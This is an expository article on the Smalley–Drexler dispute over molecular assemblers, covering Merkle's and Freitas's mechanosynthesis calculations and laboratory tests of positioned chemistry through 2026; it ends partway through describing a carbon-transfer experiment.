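# How Ralph Merkle, Robert Freitas and Ray Kurzweil answered Richard Smalley on molecular assemblers

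## Smalley's objections and the people who answered them

A molecular assembler is a proposed machine that builds atomically precise products by guiding reactive molecules into position. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, summarized the book's assemblers as machines that would build anything with absolute precision and no pollution. Nobody has built one, and in 2001 Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, wrote that nobody ever would. Over the next two years, he and Drexler argued in public about whether such a machine is possible.

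Three other people took Drexler's side. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist and by 2003 a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had been publishing quantum-chemical studies of molecular tools since 1991. Robert Freitas had studied self-replicating systems for NASA and was writing *Nanomedicine*, a multivolume work on medical machines that had not yet been built. According to the online magazine Edge, Smalley himself was one of Freitas's patrons. Merkle and Freitas helped write the first joint reply to Smalley, answered him again in a 2004 book, and co-authored papers on laboratory experiments in positioned chemistry in 2025 and 2026. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for forecasts based on technological trends, defended Drexler in a December 2003 essay and again in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

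### Chemistry by position

Two atoms form a bond when sharing electrons leaves them with less energy together than they had apart. Breaking the bond means putting that energy back. A reaction breaks some bonds and makes others, and chemists picture it as a journey across a landscape where each point is one arrangement of all the atoms and its height is the energy of that arrangement. Stable molecules sit in the valleys. To turn into something else, they have to cross a pass, and often several passes lead out of the same valley to different products. Locating a point on this landscape takes three coordinates for every atom that moves, so ten atoms need thirty, compared with two on an ordinary map.

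In a flask, molecules in a liquid collide at random and in every orientation. The chemist influences how they react by choosing the ingredients, solvent, temperature and sometimes a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being consumed. Mechanosynthesis is chemical synthesis in which a mechanically positioned tool determines where a bond forms or breaks. The tool holds a reactive molecule at one site on a workpiece, so that it reacts there and not at an identical site less than a nanometer (a billionth of a meter) away.

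Drexler has always maintained that his machines would position reactive molecules, but Smalley's best-known attack described a machine that picks up single atoms. Much of the quarrel was about that difference.

### The objection in 1997

Smalley had earlier been hopeful about something that sounds rather similar. Foresight Institute's *Why did Smalley change his mind?* reproduces passages from one of his talks, in which he imagined building on the "dry side", without water or living cells, objects as exact in their atoms as those that life makes. He expected the important technologies to come from learning to put things together one atom at a time. (The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded and chaired, promoted his program, and its pages on the dispute are those of a party to it.)

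By the end of 1997, a page on Rice's website carried Smalley's objection. Bishop (1997) and Leitl (1997) copied its central passage into a mailing-list thread titled *Smalley's Objection to MNT feasibility* (MNT is molecular nanotechnology). Smalley wrote that Drexler's mechanical robot assembler would almost certainly work at lengths above one nanometer, but he saw a problem inside the cubic nanometer around the reaction site. A reaction there runs over an energy landscape of some 10 to 30 dimensions, and a "completely universal" assembler would have to control the atoms it adds or removes and every atom within a few bond lengths of them. If any of these moved freely, nothing would guarantee that only the desired product formed. But the robot's fingers would also be made of atoms, he argued, and one cubic nanometer does not have room for both the fingers and the atoms of the product.

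That November Smalley had given the keynote address to about 325 people at the fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology in Palo Alto, California. Merkle gave the Foresight Institute's introduction to the meeting. In an interview afterward with Pescovitz, in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, Smalley already spoke of "fat fingers and sticky fingers". He said that 10 or 20 atoms are critically involved in a reaction, and that each can move in three directions, which gives up to 60 motions to control. A robot's finger cannot build with atoms by itself, he said, but with a catalyst or an enzyme at its end, "then I think you can do it." He still had doubts about size. Plans for abundant cheap goods assumed assemblers a micron (a thousandth of a millimeter) across, and he asked what would happen to those plans if an assembler took up a cubic centimeter.

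It is uncertain how far Smalley and Merkle argued this out in person. Bishop wrote that they had debated it on a panel at the conference, called the debate "somewhat productive" and had heard that it continued over dinner. The conference program, Foresight Institute's *Talks and Posters*, lists a talk by each man but no panel, though there may have been an unscheduled one. According to Leitl's one-line summary, Merkle answered that his computer models showed the problem did not exist. Leitl was inclined to believe this for rigidly held tools, but he had other worries, including positioning accuracy (an error of 10 trillionths of a meter seemed tolerable to him, but 100 trillionths too much) and how anyone would build the first machine.

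### Gray goo and public money

Until 2000 this was a technical disagreement among people who mostly got along. Then it became linked to fears of gray goo, a hypothetical disaster in which self-replicating machines consume the natural environment. Freitas analyzed the scenario in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, describing robots that can operate on their own in nature and convert living matter across the globe into copies of themselves. Drexler had warned of replicating assemblers in his 1986 book. In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote about the technology's dangers in *Wired* magazine, and in 2002 Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a novel on the theme.

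Smalley had a particular reason to mind, because he was the leading scientific advocate of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal research program that the United States launched in 2000. Rice University's *Nanotech pioneer, Nobel laureate Richard Smalley dead at 62* (2005) describes his testimony to Congress on its behalf and puts federal spending for 2005 at more than $1 billion. In a statement for a government report on the social effects of nanotechnology, excerpted in Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots*, he acknowledged that some people feared a new form of life, a microscopic robot able to copy itself and make almost anything else. He called such robots "an impossible, childish fantasy" and urged people not to let the nightmare frighten them away from nanotechnology.

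Drexler shared this fear but concluded the opposite, that the potential for abuse was a reason for the United States and its allies to pursue the research vigorously. He also argued that calming the public by falsely claiming assemblers were impossible would lead to a backlash against scientists.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley made his case to general readers in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in September 2001. The subtitle was a question about how soon Drexler's robots would arrive, followed by the answer "never". As the issue came out, Finney (2001) posted long excerpts to a mailing list in *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*.

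Smalley wrote that the electronic "glue" between atoms depends on the exact position and identity of all the atoms nearby, rather than belonging to each bond separately. A robot arm that inserts one atom therefore disturbs the neighbors and has to control them too, perhaps with an additional arm for each. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes Smalley as saying that in an ordinary reaction, five to 15 atoms near the reaction site move together in an intricate way, in a space no more than a nanometer on each side. He had earlier given the number as at least 10.

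Smalley's fat fingers objection is that the manipulators needed to control a reaction cannot all fit at the reaction site, because they are made of atoms and cannot shrink below a certain size. His sticky fingers objection is that an atom will often stick to the manipulator holding it, so the robot cannot release it in the right spot. The word "often" leaves some releases possible, yet Smalley called both problems fundamental and unavoidable, and concluded that self-replicating mechanical robots of this kind cannot exist in our world.

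By 17 December 2001, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, where Drexler was a research fellow, had posted a reply online. Davis (2001) pointed fellow list members to it that day in *nanotech and self-replication discussion*. The institute posted it together with an answer to George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist who had criticized assemblers in the same issue. Drexler, Merkle, Freitas, David Forrest, J. Storrs Hall, Neil Jacobstein, Tom McKendree and Christine Peterson wrote the reply. They argued from known reactions, experiments with probe microscopes and the cell's machinery.

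In April 2003 Drexler followed with an open letter to Smalley, which he also sent to several dozen researchers, officials and journalists. He accused Smalley of attacking a straw man. Like enzymes, he wrote, proposed assemblers neither had nor needed "Smalley fingers". He closed by citing Smalley's own remark that a scientist who calls something impossible is probably wrong. In July he sent a second letter pressing for the answer Smalley had promised.

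### Enzymes, water and the exchange of December 2003

On 1 December 2003, *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, reprinted Drexler's first letter, followed by a reply from Smalley, a response from Drexler and a final reply from Smalley.

Smalley began by apologizing for any offense and said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had led him into nanotechnology. He was pleased that Drexler seemed to agree about the fingers. He then extended the objection from atoms to larger building blocks, arguing that a reactive molecule has several atoms that might go astray and so would need even more fingers.

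Smalley then took up Drexler's comparison with enzymes and ribosomes. An enzyme is a large molecule, usually a protein, whose folded shape holds the reacting molecules and guides them to one product. A ribosome is the structure in a living cell that joins amino acids into proteins in the order that the genes specify. Smalley agreed that an assembler could do precise chemistry if it used something like these. This main concession is close to what he had told Pescovitz in 1997. Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* treats it as giving up the central scientific issue.

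Smalley disagreed, because he thought the concession raised new problems. He asked where the enzymes would come from, whether the robot had a living cell inside it, and how it would pick out the right enzyme, hold it properly, notice damage and correct mistakes. He also wrote that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so they cannot build anything that is chemically unstable in water. Biology makes a vast range of things, but not silicon crystals, steel, copper, aluminum or titanium, and he did not see how the robot could make a radio or a laser without such materials.

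Smalley argued that water gives biological molecules their exact shapes by attracting some parts of a molecule, repelling others, dissolving charged particles and forming weak bonds of its own. A chemist who wanted enzyme-like precision without water would have to replace all of these effects. He told Drexler that a robot that relied on water would share the limits and vulnerabilities of living things, while one that worked without it would depend on a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". He asked Drexler to describe that chemistry.

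Drexler answered that he was proposing a factory without enzymes, living cells or roaming robots. A nanofactory would be an enclosed system of molecular machinery that makes larger products. Computers would direct the work, conveyors would carry the parts, and positioning devices would press reactive molecules together in the right alignment. Chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site could reproduce the effects of solvents and catalysts. Baum's feature also includes his answer to the objection about fingers, which is that the atoms of a reacting molecule stay bonded to their neighbors, so nothing else has to hold them. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers would change the conditions or choose another target. To reach such factories, he proposed starting with molecular machines that assemble themselves in solution and using each generation to gain more control over the next.

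In his closing letter, Smalley complained that Drexler had turned away from discussing real chemistry. He agreed that a robot arm pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but said it will usually be the wrong one, because motion along a few directions cannot steer atoms through a many-dimensional landscape. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. Getting the right reaction, he argued, requires something very much like an enzyme, with a sizable group of other atoms arranged around the reactants to activate them and bring them together. He now wrote that any such system needs a liquid medium. For known enzymes that liquid has to be water, which would limit the products to little beyond "the meat and bone of biology".

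Smalley ended by describing a visit to a school district near Houston, where he had spoken to about 700 students. Nearly half of the 30 best essays they had written for the occasion treated self-replicating nanobots as possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried. He told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children."

Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, sided with Drexler and cited living things as his main evidence. His essay was dated the same day as the *Chemical & Engineering News* issue. The following month the magazine printed eight letters from readers. Merkle, who was not a neutral judge, reviewed them in Foresight Institute's *Letters about Drexler/Smalley debate* and counted five in favor of molecular manufacturing, one clearly against and two skeptical.

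Smalley died of cancer on 28 October 2005, aged 62, two decades before the laboratory experiments that Merkle and Freitas co-authored.

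## Merkle's and Freitas's arguments and calculations

In section 6.3.2 of *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle made a longer case using the same material as the 2001 joint reply, which Drexler later cited as *A Debate About Assemblers*. They noted that fat fingers and sticky fingers are both objections to mechanosynthesis. The possibility of self-replication, which had frightened the public, is a separate matter.

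### How many fingers a reaction needs

Smalley counted five to 15 atoms in motion around an ordinary reaction. Freitas and Merkle counted reactants instead, and wrote that many reactions have fewer than five and often only two, so one reactant can sit on a surface while a single tool brings up the other. Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee had already joined carbon monoxide to an iron atom in 1999 with a scanning tunneling microscope (STM), which images and alters surfaces atom by atom using the current between a probe and the surface.

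Both counts can be right, since one reactant may contain a dozen atoms. The reply works only if Drexler was right to tell Smalley that existing bonds hold most of those atoms in place. That is a fair assumption for a small, stiff molecule fixed to a stiff tool, but a poor one if the molecule can swivel or bend. Merkle had encountered such a case himself.

Merkle (1997), in *A Proposed Metabolism for a Hydrocarbon Assembler*, described a simplified assembler that would make only stiff structures of carbon and hydrogen. Using only two elements leaves far fewer local arrangements of atoms to analyze. The paper considers butadiyne, a straight rod of four carbon atoms with a hydrogen at each end, as a source of carbon. A rod bonded to one tool can still rotate around the new bond, so Merkle preferred to grip it with two. He also had to worry that a tool aimed at one bond would react with the triple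 bond next to it, or that the rod would slip past. Freitas and Merkle say that reactions in the 1997 paper bring together two to four reactants on the tips of tools. Four tips are easier to fit than 15, but they are still made of atoms and have to meet at one spot, so crowding constrains each design without ruling out every design.

Freitas and Merkle also had a fallback in case single atoms and small molecules proved too hard to handle. Ordinary chemistry can make parts of 10 to 100 atoms in bulk, and a machine can then position them. The two men pointed out that "atomically precise" describes the product, not the way of making it. In 2000, Merkle had proposed using building blocks of ten to ten thousand atoms or more, according to the *Annotated Bibliography on Diamond Mechanosynthesis* of the Nanofactory Collaboration, a research network he and Freitas founded in 2001. Larger parts leave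 more room for the tools, but they limit what the machine can build, and there is still a reaction to control wherever two parts meet.

Their last argument is about the burden of proof. One working design would show that assemblers are possible, while a proof that they are impossible has to cover every design, including those not yet thought of. Computer scientists have such a proof for the halting problem (no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop), but Smalley offered nothing comparable. The argument is a good answer to his claim that assemblers will never exist, but it gives no reason to think that any particular assembler would work. Neither do the book's stories of experts who were wrong, such as Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

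### The ribosome and its limits

Freitas and Merkle argued that if Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem were fundamental, no set of reactions could build a useful range of precise structures by positioning molecules. Ribosomes build proteins this way, so they are an existence proof that such construction is possible.

A ribosome avoids sticking because each amino acid arrives on a carrier molecule that holds it by a fairly weak bond. The growing protein leaves its old carrier and forms a stronger bond with the newly arrived amino acid, which releases energy and leaves the old carrier empty.

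A ribosome, however, works in water and makes the same kind of link over and over, producing a flexible protein chain that then folds into its final shape by itself. In diamond, every interior carbon atom is bonded to four neighbors at rigid angles. A machine that builds diamond in a vacuum also has to work on unfinished surfaces with dangling bonds (unsatisfied, reactive bonds on surface atoms), which a ribosome never has to deal with. Elsewhere in their book, Freitas and Merkle themselves call the ribosome's positional assembly "rudimentary". They prefer diamondoid, a diamond-like solid held together by a dense network of strong bonds, because it is stronger and more rigid than biological material and vibrates less. The ribosome is no evidence that a machine can assemble a material with those properties.

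The same gap came up in a 2005 debate at the University of Nottingham. One speaker called biology "a tremendous existence proof" of sophisticated nanoscale machines, then asked whether it also proved Drexler's version feasible. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham, was the corresponding author for the published record of the debate.

### Thermal motion

Anything warm jitters, including the arm that holds a molecular tool. In a letter that Christine Peterson reproduced in *Nanotechnology debate*, Merkle answered a critic who thought this would ruin an assembler's accuracy by referring him to published calculations. The simplest of these treats the arm as a spring. Heat gives a spring an average energy of ½kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature, and setting this equal to the energy of stretching gives

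position spread = √(kT / stiffness).

Suppose the arm has a stiffness of 10 newtons per meter, so a billionth of a newton pushes the tip aside by 0.1 nanometers. At 300 K, about room temperature, kT is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Dividing by 10 and taking the square root gives 2 × 10⁻¹¹ meters, or 0.02 nanometers. Bonded carbon atoms in diamond are 0.154 nanometers apart.

How often such a tool would miss depends on the job. On one common diamond face, neighboring hydrogen atoms are 0.25 nanometers apart, and the tip would have to stray by about six times its usual spread to end up closer to the wrong atom. If the errors follow a bell curve, that would happen less than once in a billion tries along any one direction. But an error of half a carbon-carbon bond length would occur about once in 6,000 tries, which is too often for a product with many thousands of parts. Cooling to 77 K, the temperature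 of liquid nitrogen, halves the spread to 0.01 nanometers, the error Leitl considered tolerable in 1997.

Freitas and Merkle estimated that a jointed arm 200 to 300 nanometers in size could reach across 100 nanometers, while the crystals that move an STM's probe would need to be about 10,000 nanometers in size for the same reach. This partly answers Smalley's old question about assemblers a cubic centimeter in size. However, a longer arm of the same thickness is less stiff and jitters more.

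The points above concern whether the tool reaches the right place. Smalley's deeper doubt was whether the right reaction would follow, and Merkle and Freitas used quantum chemistry to address it.

### Removing a hydrogen atom

Hydrogen atoms cap the surface of ordinary diamond and make it unreactive. Before a machine can add anything to the surface, it has to remove a chosen hydrogen atom to leave a reactive site, a step called hydrogen abstraction. Musgrave, Perry, Merkle and colleagues (1991) proposed a tool for this in *Theoretical studies of a hydrogen abstraction tool for nanotechnology*. Its tip is a pair of carbon atoms joined by a triple bond. The inner carbon is attached to a handle, and the outer one lacks the hydrogen it would normally carry, which makes the tool a radical, a molecule with an unpaired electron. The tip is slim and has a very strong affinity for hydrogen.

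The operator lowers the tip over the chosen hydrogen atom until the atom jumps across, then withdraws the tip. To see how easily the jump would happen, Musgrave and colleagues calculated the energy barrier for taking hydrogen from five small molecules. One was isobutane, whose central carbon atom is bonded to three carbons and one hydrogen, like an atom on the diamond face they had in mind. The calculated barrier was zero for isobutane and under 7.7 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol) for the others, except acetylene. For comparison, kT at room temperature is about 0.6 kcal/mol.

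A barrier of 7.7 is low. By the standard reaction-rate formula, (kT/h)·e^(−barrier/kT), where h is Planck's constant, a molecule at room temperature crosses it in less than a tenth of a microsecond on average. In 2006 Temelso, Sherrill, Merkle and Freitas repeated the work with more accurate methods and found almost no barrier for hydrogen on diamond-type carbon. The Nanofactory Collaboration's bibliography also includes simulations by other groups. In a 1996 simulation, Brenner and colleagues pressed a diamond tip carrying six of these radicals against a diamond surface, and five of them took a hydrogen atom within 1.25 trillionths of a second. Pushing the tip a further 0.25 nanometers down permanently damaged the bump meant to protect the radicals.

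The abstraction tool is designed to keep the hydrogen it removes, so releasing the hydrogen is a problem only when the tool has to be reused. Its bond to hydrogen has a strength of about 133 kcal/mol, compared with about 96 in isobutane. Musgrave and colleagues suggested discarding each tip after one use, or freeing the hydrogen with heat, light, mechanical force or another reaction. In a passage from his 1997 paper, copied online as *A hydrogen deposition tool* (2008), Merkle called it "obvious" to transfer the hydrogen to a second tool that holds it weakly. That step requires energy, which a machine could supply by bonding another tool to the spent tip and then pulling the two apart. Freitas and several Russian colleagues worked out the motions in a 2010 study, which Foresight Institute's *Modeling the recharging of used hydrogen abstraction tool* describes as the first extensive analysis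 of tool trajectories in diamond mechanosynthesis.

### Letting go

Hydrogen also gives the simplest answer to Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection. The tool holds the atom as strongly as Smalley thought, but diamond holds it more strongly. A deposition tool with a germanium tip binds a hydrogen atom by about 85 kcal/mol, and an open site on diamond binds it by about 96. Once the two are close enough for the atom to cross freely, the outcome depends on the difference, about 10 kcal/mol. At room temperature, the odds that the atom ends up on the diamond are roughly e^(10/0.6), or 20 million to one.

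This works for any tool, atom and workpiece if the bond strengths are in the right order and no other reaction is easier. Carbon is harder to handle than hydrogen because it forms several bonds, so more can go wrong.

Merkle's work in 1997 on an early design for a tool to place a carbon dimer (C2), two bonded carbon atoms, showed that a calculated success is only as reliable as the method used. The danger was that the loaded tool would rearrange itself into a different, useless molecule. *Dimer deposition tools* (2008), another passage copied from his paper, gives two calculations of the barrier that prevents this. A fast approximate method put it at about 60 kcal/mol, and a more accurate one at about 8. With a barrier of 60, the tool would outlast the universe. With a barrier of 8, it would rearrange in about a tenth of a microsecond at room temperature, though it might last a thousand years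 at 77 K. Merkle concluded that the tool was unlikely to work reliably at room temperature. He rightly added that more computing power, several methods and more researchers would make such results more trustworthy.

### Placing two carbon atoms

Merkle and Freitas published their replacement tool in August 2003, according to Freitas's *Publications of Robert A. Freitas Jr*, four months before Smalley asked in print for the chemistry. Its body is a small cage with the same structure as diamond. Two germanium atoms in the cage hold the dimer between them, and they can release it because germanium bonds to carbon less strongly than carbon does. A machine presses the dimer onto a bare diamond surface until both carbon atoms bond to it, then pulls the tool back, breaking the bonds to germanium and leaving the dimer behind. The empty tool can be recharged with acetylene, a common gas whose molecule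 is a carbon dimer with a hydrogen atom at each end.

They analyzed the tool with density functional theory, a standard approximate method for computing the energies and structures of molecules from quantum mechanics. The first paper covered the tool alone. Later ones added the diamond surface, and in *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III*, Peng, Freitas, Merkle and colleagues (2006) simulated silicon, germanium and tin versions of the tool moving above it. According to Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200-atom surface*, the germanium version successfully placed its dimer on a surface of 200 atoms at both 80 K and 300 K, and the work took more than 100,000 hours of processor time. Merkle adds in his letter that the paper gives the error the tool can tolerate in each direction and rotation.

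*Design and Analysis of a Molecular Tool for Carbon Transfer in Mechanosynthesis* presents a rival design made only of carbon and hydrogen, and gives a target for how strongly a tool should bind the carbon it carries. Diamond, graphene and nanotubes bind their carbon with 159 to 170 kcal/mol per atom. A tool should bind it less tightly, so that the transfer releases energy, but must hold the dimer firmly enough to keep it from falling off or turning over on the way.

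Zyvex Labs' *Simple tool for positional diamond mechanosynthesis, and its method of manufacture*, the patent on Freitas's method, describes how to make the first tool, starting with tip molecules made by ordinary bulk chemistry. These molecules attach upside down to a surface, a diamond crystal grows around each one from a gas, and the crystal then breaks off as a handle with the tip already in place. This procedure is a plan, and every step would need its own proof in the laboratory.

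Even a perfect dimer tool would not be the universal assembler that Smalley criticized in 1997. Freitas, Allis and Merkle searched for more germanium tips in *Horizontal Ge-Substituted Polymantane-Based C2 Dimer Placement Tooltip Motifs for Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (2006). Allis said when presenting the work that no single tip could be expected to make every structure.

### Nine tools that can make one another

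The largest of these projects took three years. In *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis*, Freitas and Merkle (2008) proposed nine tools made of carbon, hydrogen and germanium. The three main ones remove hydrogen, donate hydrogen and place carbon dimers. The other six hold parts, move hydrogen between tools or carry a single carbon or germanium atom. In theory, the set can use methane, acetylene, hydrogen and a simple germanium gas to build diamond, graphene and nanotubes, recharge itself and make new copies of all nine tools. The set does not include the machine that positions the tools.

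The tools work together, for example, to add one carbon atom to a diamond surface. The abstraction tool removes a hydrogen atom and leaves a dangling bond. A germanium tool brings in a carbon atom with two hydrogens attached, the carbon bonds to the open site, and the tool pulls away. A donation tool then adds a third hydrogen to cap the new carbon.

Freitas and Merkle worked out 65 such sequences, totaling 328 steps, again using density functional theory. They also listed 354 side reactions that could spoil a step, and reported 1,321 energies. They expected high reliability at 80 K and moderate reliability at 300 K. *Mechanosynthetic build sequences*, an independent developer's page, highlights one problem they ran into, the formation of five-membered rings of atoms that disrupt the diamond lattice.

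In their patent on the toolset, *Positional diamondoid mechanosynthesis*, Freitas and Merkle (2012) state the condition for success more exactly. The wanted reaction should need a mechanical push, and the barriers to unwanted reactions should be high enough to give the desired reliability at a given temperature. Some of the claims specify a vacuum and temperatures of at most 77 K or 4 K. This condition is the closest their work comes to answering Smalley's point about the many-dimensional landscape. The machine pushes along only one or two dimensions, and the designer picks molecules for which the barriers to all other reactions are too high to cross.

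Smalley had said that only a very short list of reactions would work reliably. The toolset paper lists many more, but these are computed reactions, and reliability is a demanding standard. If each step fails one time in 10,000, a product that takes 1,000 steps comes out right about 90% of the time. A product that takes 100,000 steps almost never comes out right, unless the machine can find and repair its mistakes.

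Density functional theory is often wrong by a few kcal/mol, and an error of 3 kcal/mol in a reaction barrier changes the rate at room temperature by a factor of about 150. The calculations include only the side reactions that someone thought to check. They also don't cover how to make the tips, keep stray molecules off them or find out whether a step has worked. The Nanofactory Collaboration's public list of unsolved technical challenges includes contamination, unwanted rearrangement and recharging. When the physicist Richard Jones raised difficulties of this kind in *IEEE Spectrum*, Freitas and Merkle (2008) replied in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* that several of them were "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers", but nobody could tell whether that was true without trying the reactions.

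### The plan published in 2025

In *Molecular building blocks and development strategies for molecular nanotechnology*, Merkle wrote that making a diamondoid assembler directly with existing technology "seems quite difficult" and would probably take several major stages. One reason he gave was that the proposed tools are so reactive that they need to be kept in a vacuum or a noble gas.

In 2025 the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing published a pathway in three reports. *Nanofactory Roadmap* (Freitas and Merkle, 2006), a web page since updated, lists them with the dates they were written. The main report, written in 2008, the same year as the nine-tool paper, is Freitas and Merkle's research proposal for a complete nanofactory program. Freitas alone wrote the other two. His 2009 report surveys the technologies needed for a "molecular workstation", an instrument for carrying out diamondoid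 mechanosynthesis, and his 2010 report surveys probe tips that end in a single atom.

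## Laboratory tests of positioned chemistry

Physicists were already moving single atoms and molecules with probe microscopes when Smalley wrote his article. Two experiments from those years are directly relevant to his objections.

To counter Smalley, Freitas and Merkle cited a 1999 experiment that Lee and Ho did at Cornell University on a silver surface cooled to 13 K. Steele's *CU physicists probe secrets of chemical bonding, a molecule at a time* describes how they lowered a microscope's tip over a carbon monoxide molecule and raised the voltage and current to pick it up. They then moved it to an iron atom and reversed the current, and the molecule bonded to the iron. They attached a second molecule to the same atom and checked the new bonds by measuring how the molecules vibrated. So a manipulator could release a molecule in the right place. But Lee and Ho needed electricity to release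 it, whereas Merkle's and Freitas's tools are supposed to work by positioning and pushing alone.

In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues moved single silicon atoms by force alone, using an atomic force microscope, which senses the force between a sharp tip and a surface. By pressing the tip very gently toward silicon at 78 K, they removed one chosen atom, and they also put a single atom into a chosen vacancy. In *Mechanical Atom Manipulation and Artificial Nanostructuring at Low Temperature*, Oyabu, Custance and colleagues (2006) call these operations purely mechanical because they applied no voltage between the tip and the sample. Force alone can therefore break and make strong bonds at a chosen site. However, placing a silicon atom in a vacancy in a silicon crystal is about the easiest placement possible, and it creates no new structure.

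### Moriarty's project

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham, criticized the idea but thought it deserved an experiment. In 2005 he called computer-controlled chemistry with single molecules "demonstrably valid", but pointed out that nobody had yet performed the most basic reaction in Drexler's scheme, the removal of a single hydrogen atom by mechanical means. He knew of no experimental program to develop such reactions. He thought any program would have to be limited to a narrow range of materials, and called claims of building virtually anything "fundamentally flawed".

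Three years later he had his own program, funded by a five-year grant of £1.53 million from a British research council. Work began in October 2008, with the first goal of assembling structures atom by atom on diamond. About two and a half years in, he told an interviewer that diamond was very difficult to work with and that his group had started a parallel effort on silicon, according to Foresight Institute's *Mechanical manipulation of silicon dimers on a silicon surface video*. By his own later account, ten months of work on diamond had produced only a few poorly resolved images. The group never placed carbon on the diamond surface.

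Experiments on silicon went better. The surface atoms on one common face of silicon pair up into dimers, each tilted to one side, and the Nottingham group flipped single dimers from one tilt to the other by force alone. In their grant proposal, *Mechanochemistry at the Single Bond Limit*, Moriarty, Jarvis and colleagues (2015) counted 17 papers from the group's work in this kind of microscopy. They also described an experiment in which Sugimoto and co-workers swapped tin and silicon atoms between a tip and a surface to inlay patterns of one element in the other. But they wrote that nobody had yet built a three-dimensional object one atom at a time, and they proposed to try it with a nanoparticle.

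The project therefore left the diamond calculations of Merkle and Freitas untested, but it did give Moriarty a firm opinion of Smalley's chemistry. In an interview quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, he said that Smalley had raised other important criticisms but had "misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis". Moriarty doubted Drexler's larger claims, so his judgment carries more weight than the same judgment from the Foresight Institute.

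### Turning the microscope around

The experiments that Merkle and Freitas helped to produce come from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company funded by the Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company. Both men are among several dozen co-authors on three papers from 2025 and 2026. The two 2026 papers credit them with helping to conceive the work and raise the money, and credit others with the laboratory investigation.

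In chemistry done with an STM, the end of the metal tip is one of the two reactants, but the arrangement of its atoms is usually uncertain. The microscope can show the atoms of the other reactant, a flat crystal sample. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues avoided this problem in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) by swapping the roles of tip and sample. In an inverted-mode STM, molecules standing on the sample serve as the tips that image and modify a flat crystal on the moving probe.

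The probe is a silicon pyramid about 200 micrometers tall. Heating it to 1,200 °C for five minutes blunts the point into a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometers across, which serves as the workpiece. Below the probe lies a silicon wafer with tall molecules sparsely scattered on it. As the probe passes over, each molecule acts as a stationary tip and produces its own image of the terrace. Moving to another molecule is like changing tips in an ordinary STM, except that the new tip can image exactly the same atoms.

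The molecule's body is a small diamond-like cage with a germanium atom at the top and three legs that bond it to the wafer. A carbon dimer is attached to the germanium and capped with an iodine atom. Removing the iodine leaves the outer carbon with an unpaired electron, which makes the tip the same as the one Merkle and his co-authors proposed in 1991 for removing hydrogen. The germanium serves the same function as in the later computed dimer tools, so the molecule can either remove hydrogen or place a dimer, depending on what the tip meets.

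### Removing hydrogen from silicon

For the first test, Barrera and colleagues covered the silicon terrace with hydrogen and tried to remove single atoms. They lined up an uncapped molecule with the chosen hydrogen, turned the voltage to zero, moved the two 200 picometers (trillionths of a meter) closer together and pulled back. If the image had not changed, they tried again, going 50 picometers deeper. In the example they describe in detail, the hydrogen came off at 350 picometers.

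Their calculation for this reaction is a small version of Smalley's energy landscape. It has two energy minima, one with the hydrogen on silicon and another, about 46 kcal/mol deeper, with the hydrogen on carbon. When the tool is far away, the barrier between them is about 28 kcal/mol. At the experiment's temperature of 4.4 K, heat could not carry an atom over a barrier of even 1 kcal/mol. As the tool approaches, the barrier shrinks and finally disappears, so the hydrogen can only move to the carbon. The microscope controls only the tool's distance, which is enough for this reaction.

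The tool removed a single hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials. According to the paper's supplement, it was the intended atom in 20 of those trials and a different one in seven. In the remaining trial, the molecule broke between approaches, the next approach went too deep, and a large patch of the surface lost its hydrogen. When the group then tried to remove a second hydrogen across the trough from the first, they succeeded in all 24 trials, 21 of them on target. Multiplying 20/28 by 21/24 gives a five-in-eight chance that both atoms come from the right places. A dangling bond can also hop to the other atom of its dimer, and scanning can sometimes push it back, so an operator can repair some of the misses.

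This is nearly the reverse of what Smalley expected. The chemistry was almost always right, and the aim was the weaker part.

### One carbon transfer

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used the same molecule to build by depositing carbon, rather than to remove atoms.

The operator first prepares the site. Dimers on the hydrogen-covered terrace line up in rows separated by troughs. Voltage pulses knock off two hydrogen atoms that face each other across a trough, leaving two dangling bonds. (Mechanical abstraction could also do this, but pulses are the established method.) The operator then moves the tool away from the site and raises the voltage until the iodine comes off. This change is visible in the image because the uncapped tool resolves only the rows and no longer the separate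 dimers.

Next, the operator centers the tool under the pair of dangling bonds, sets the voltage to zero and switches off the feedback that normally controls the height. The probe approaches, retracts and takes a picture, then repeats this 50 picometers deeper each time, a step less than half the length of the dimer. When both the picture and the apparent height change, the tool has lost or gained something. The operator then moves to a fresh molecule and uses it to inspect the site.

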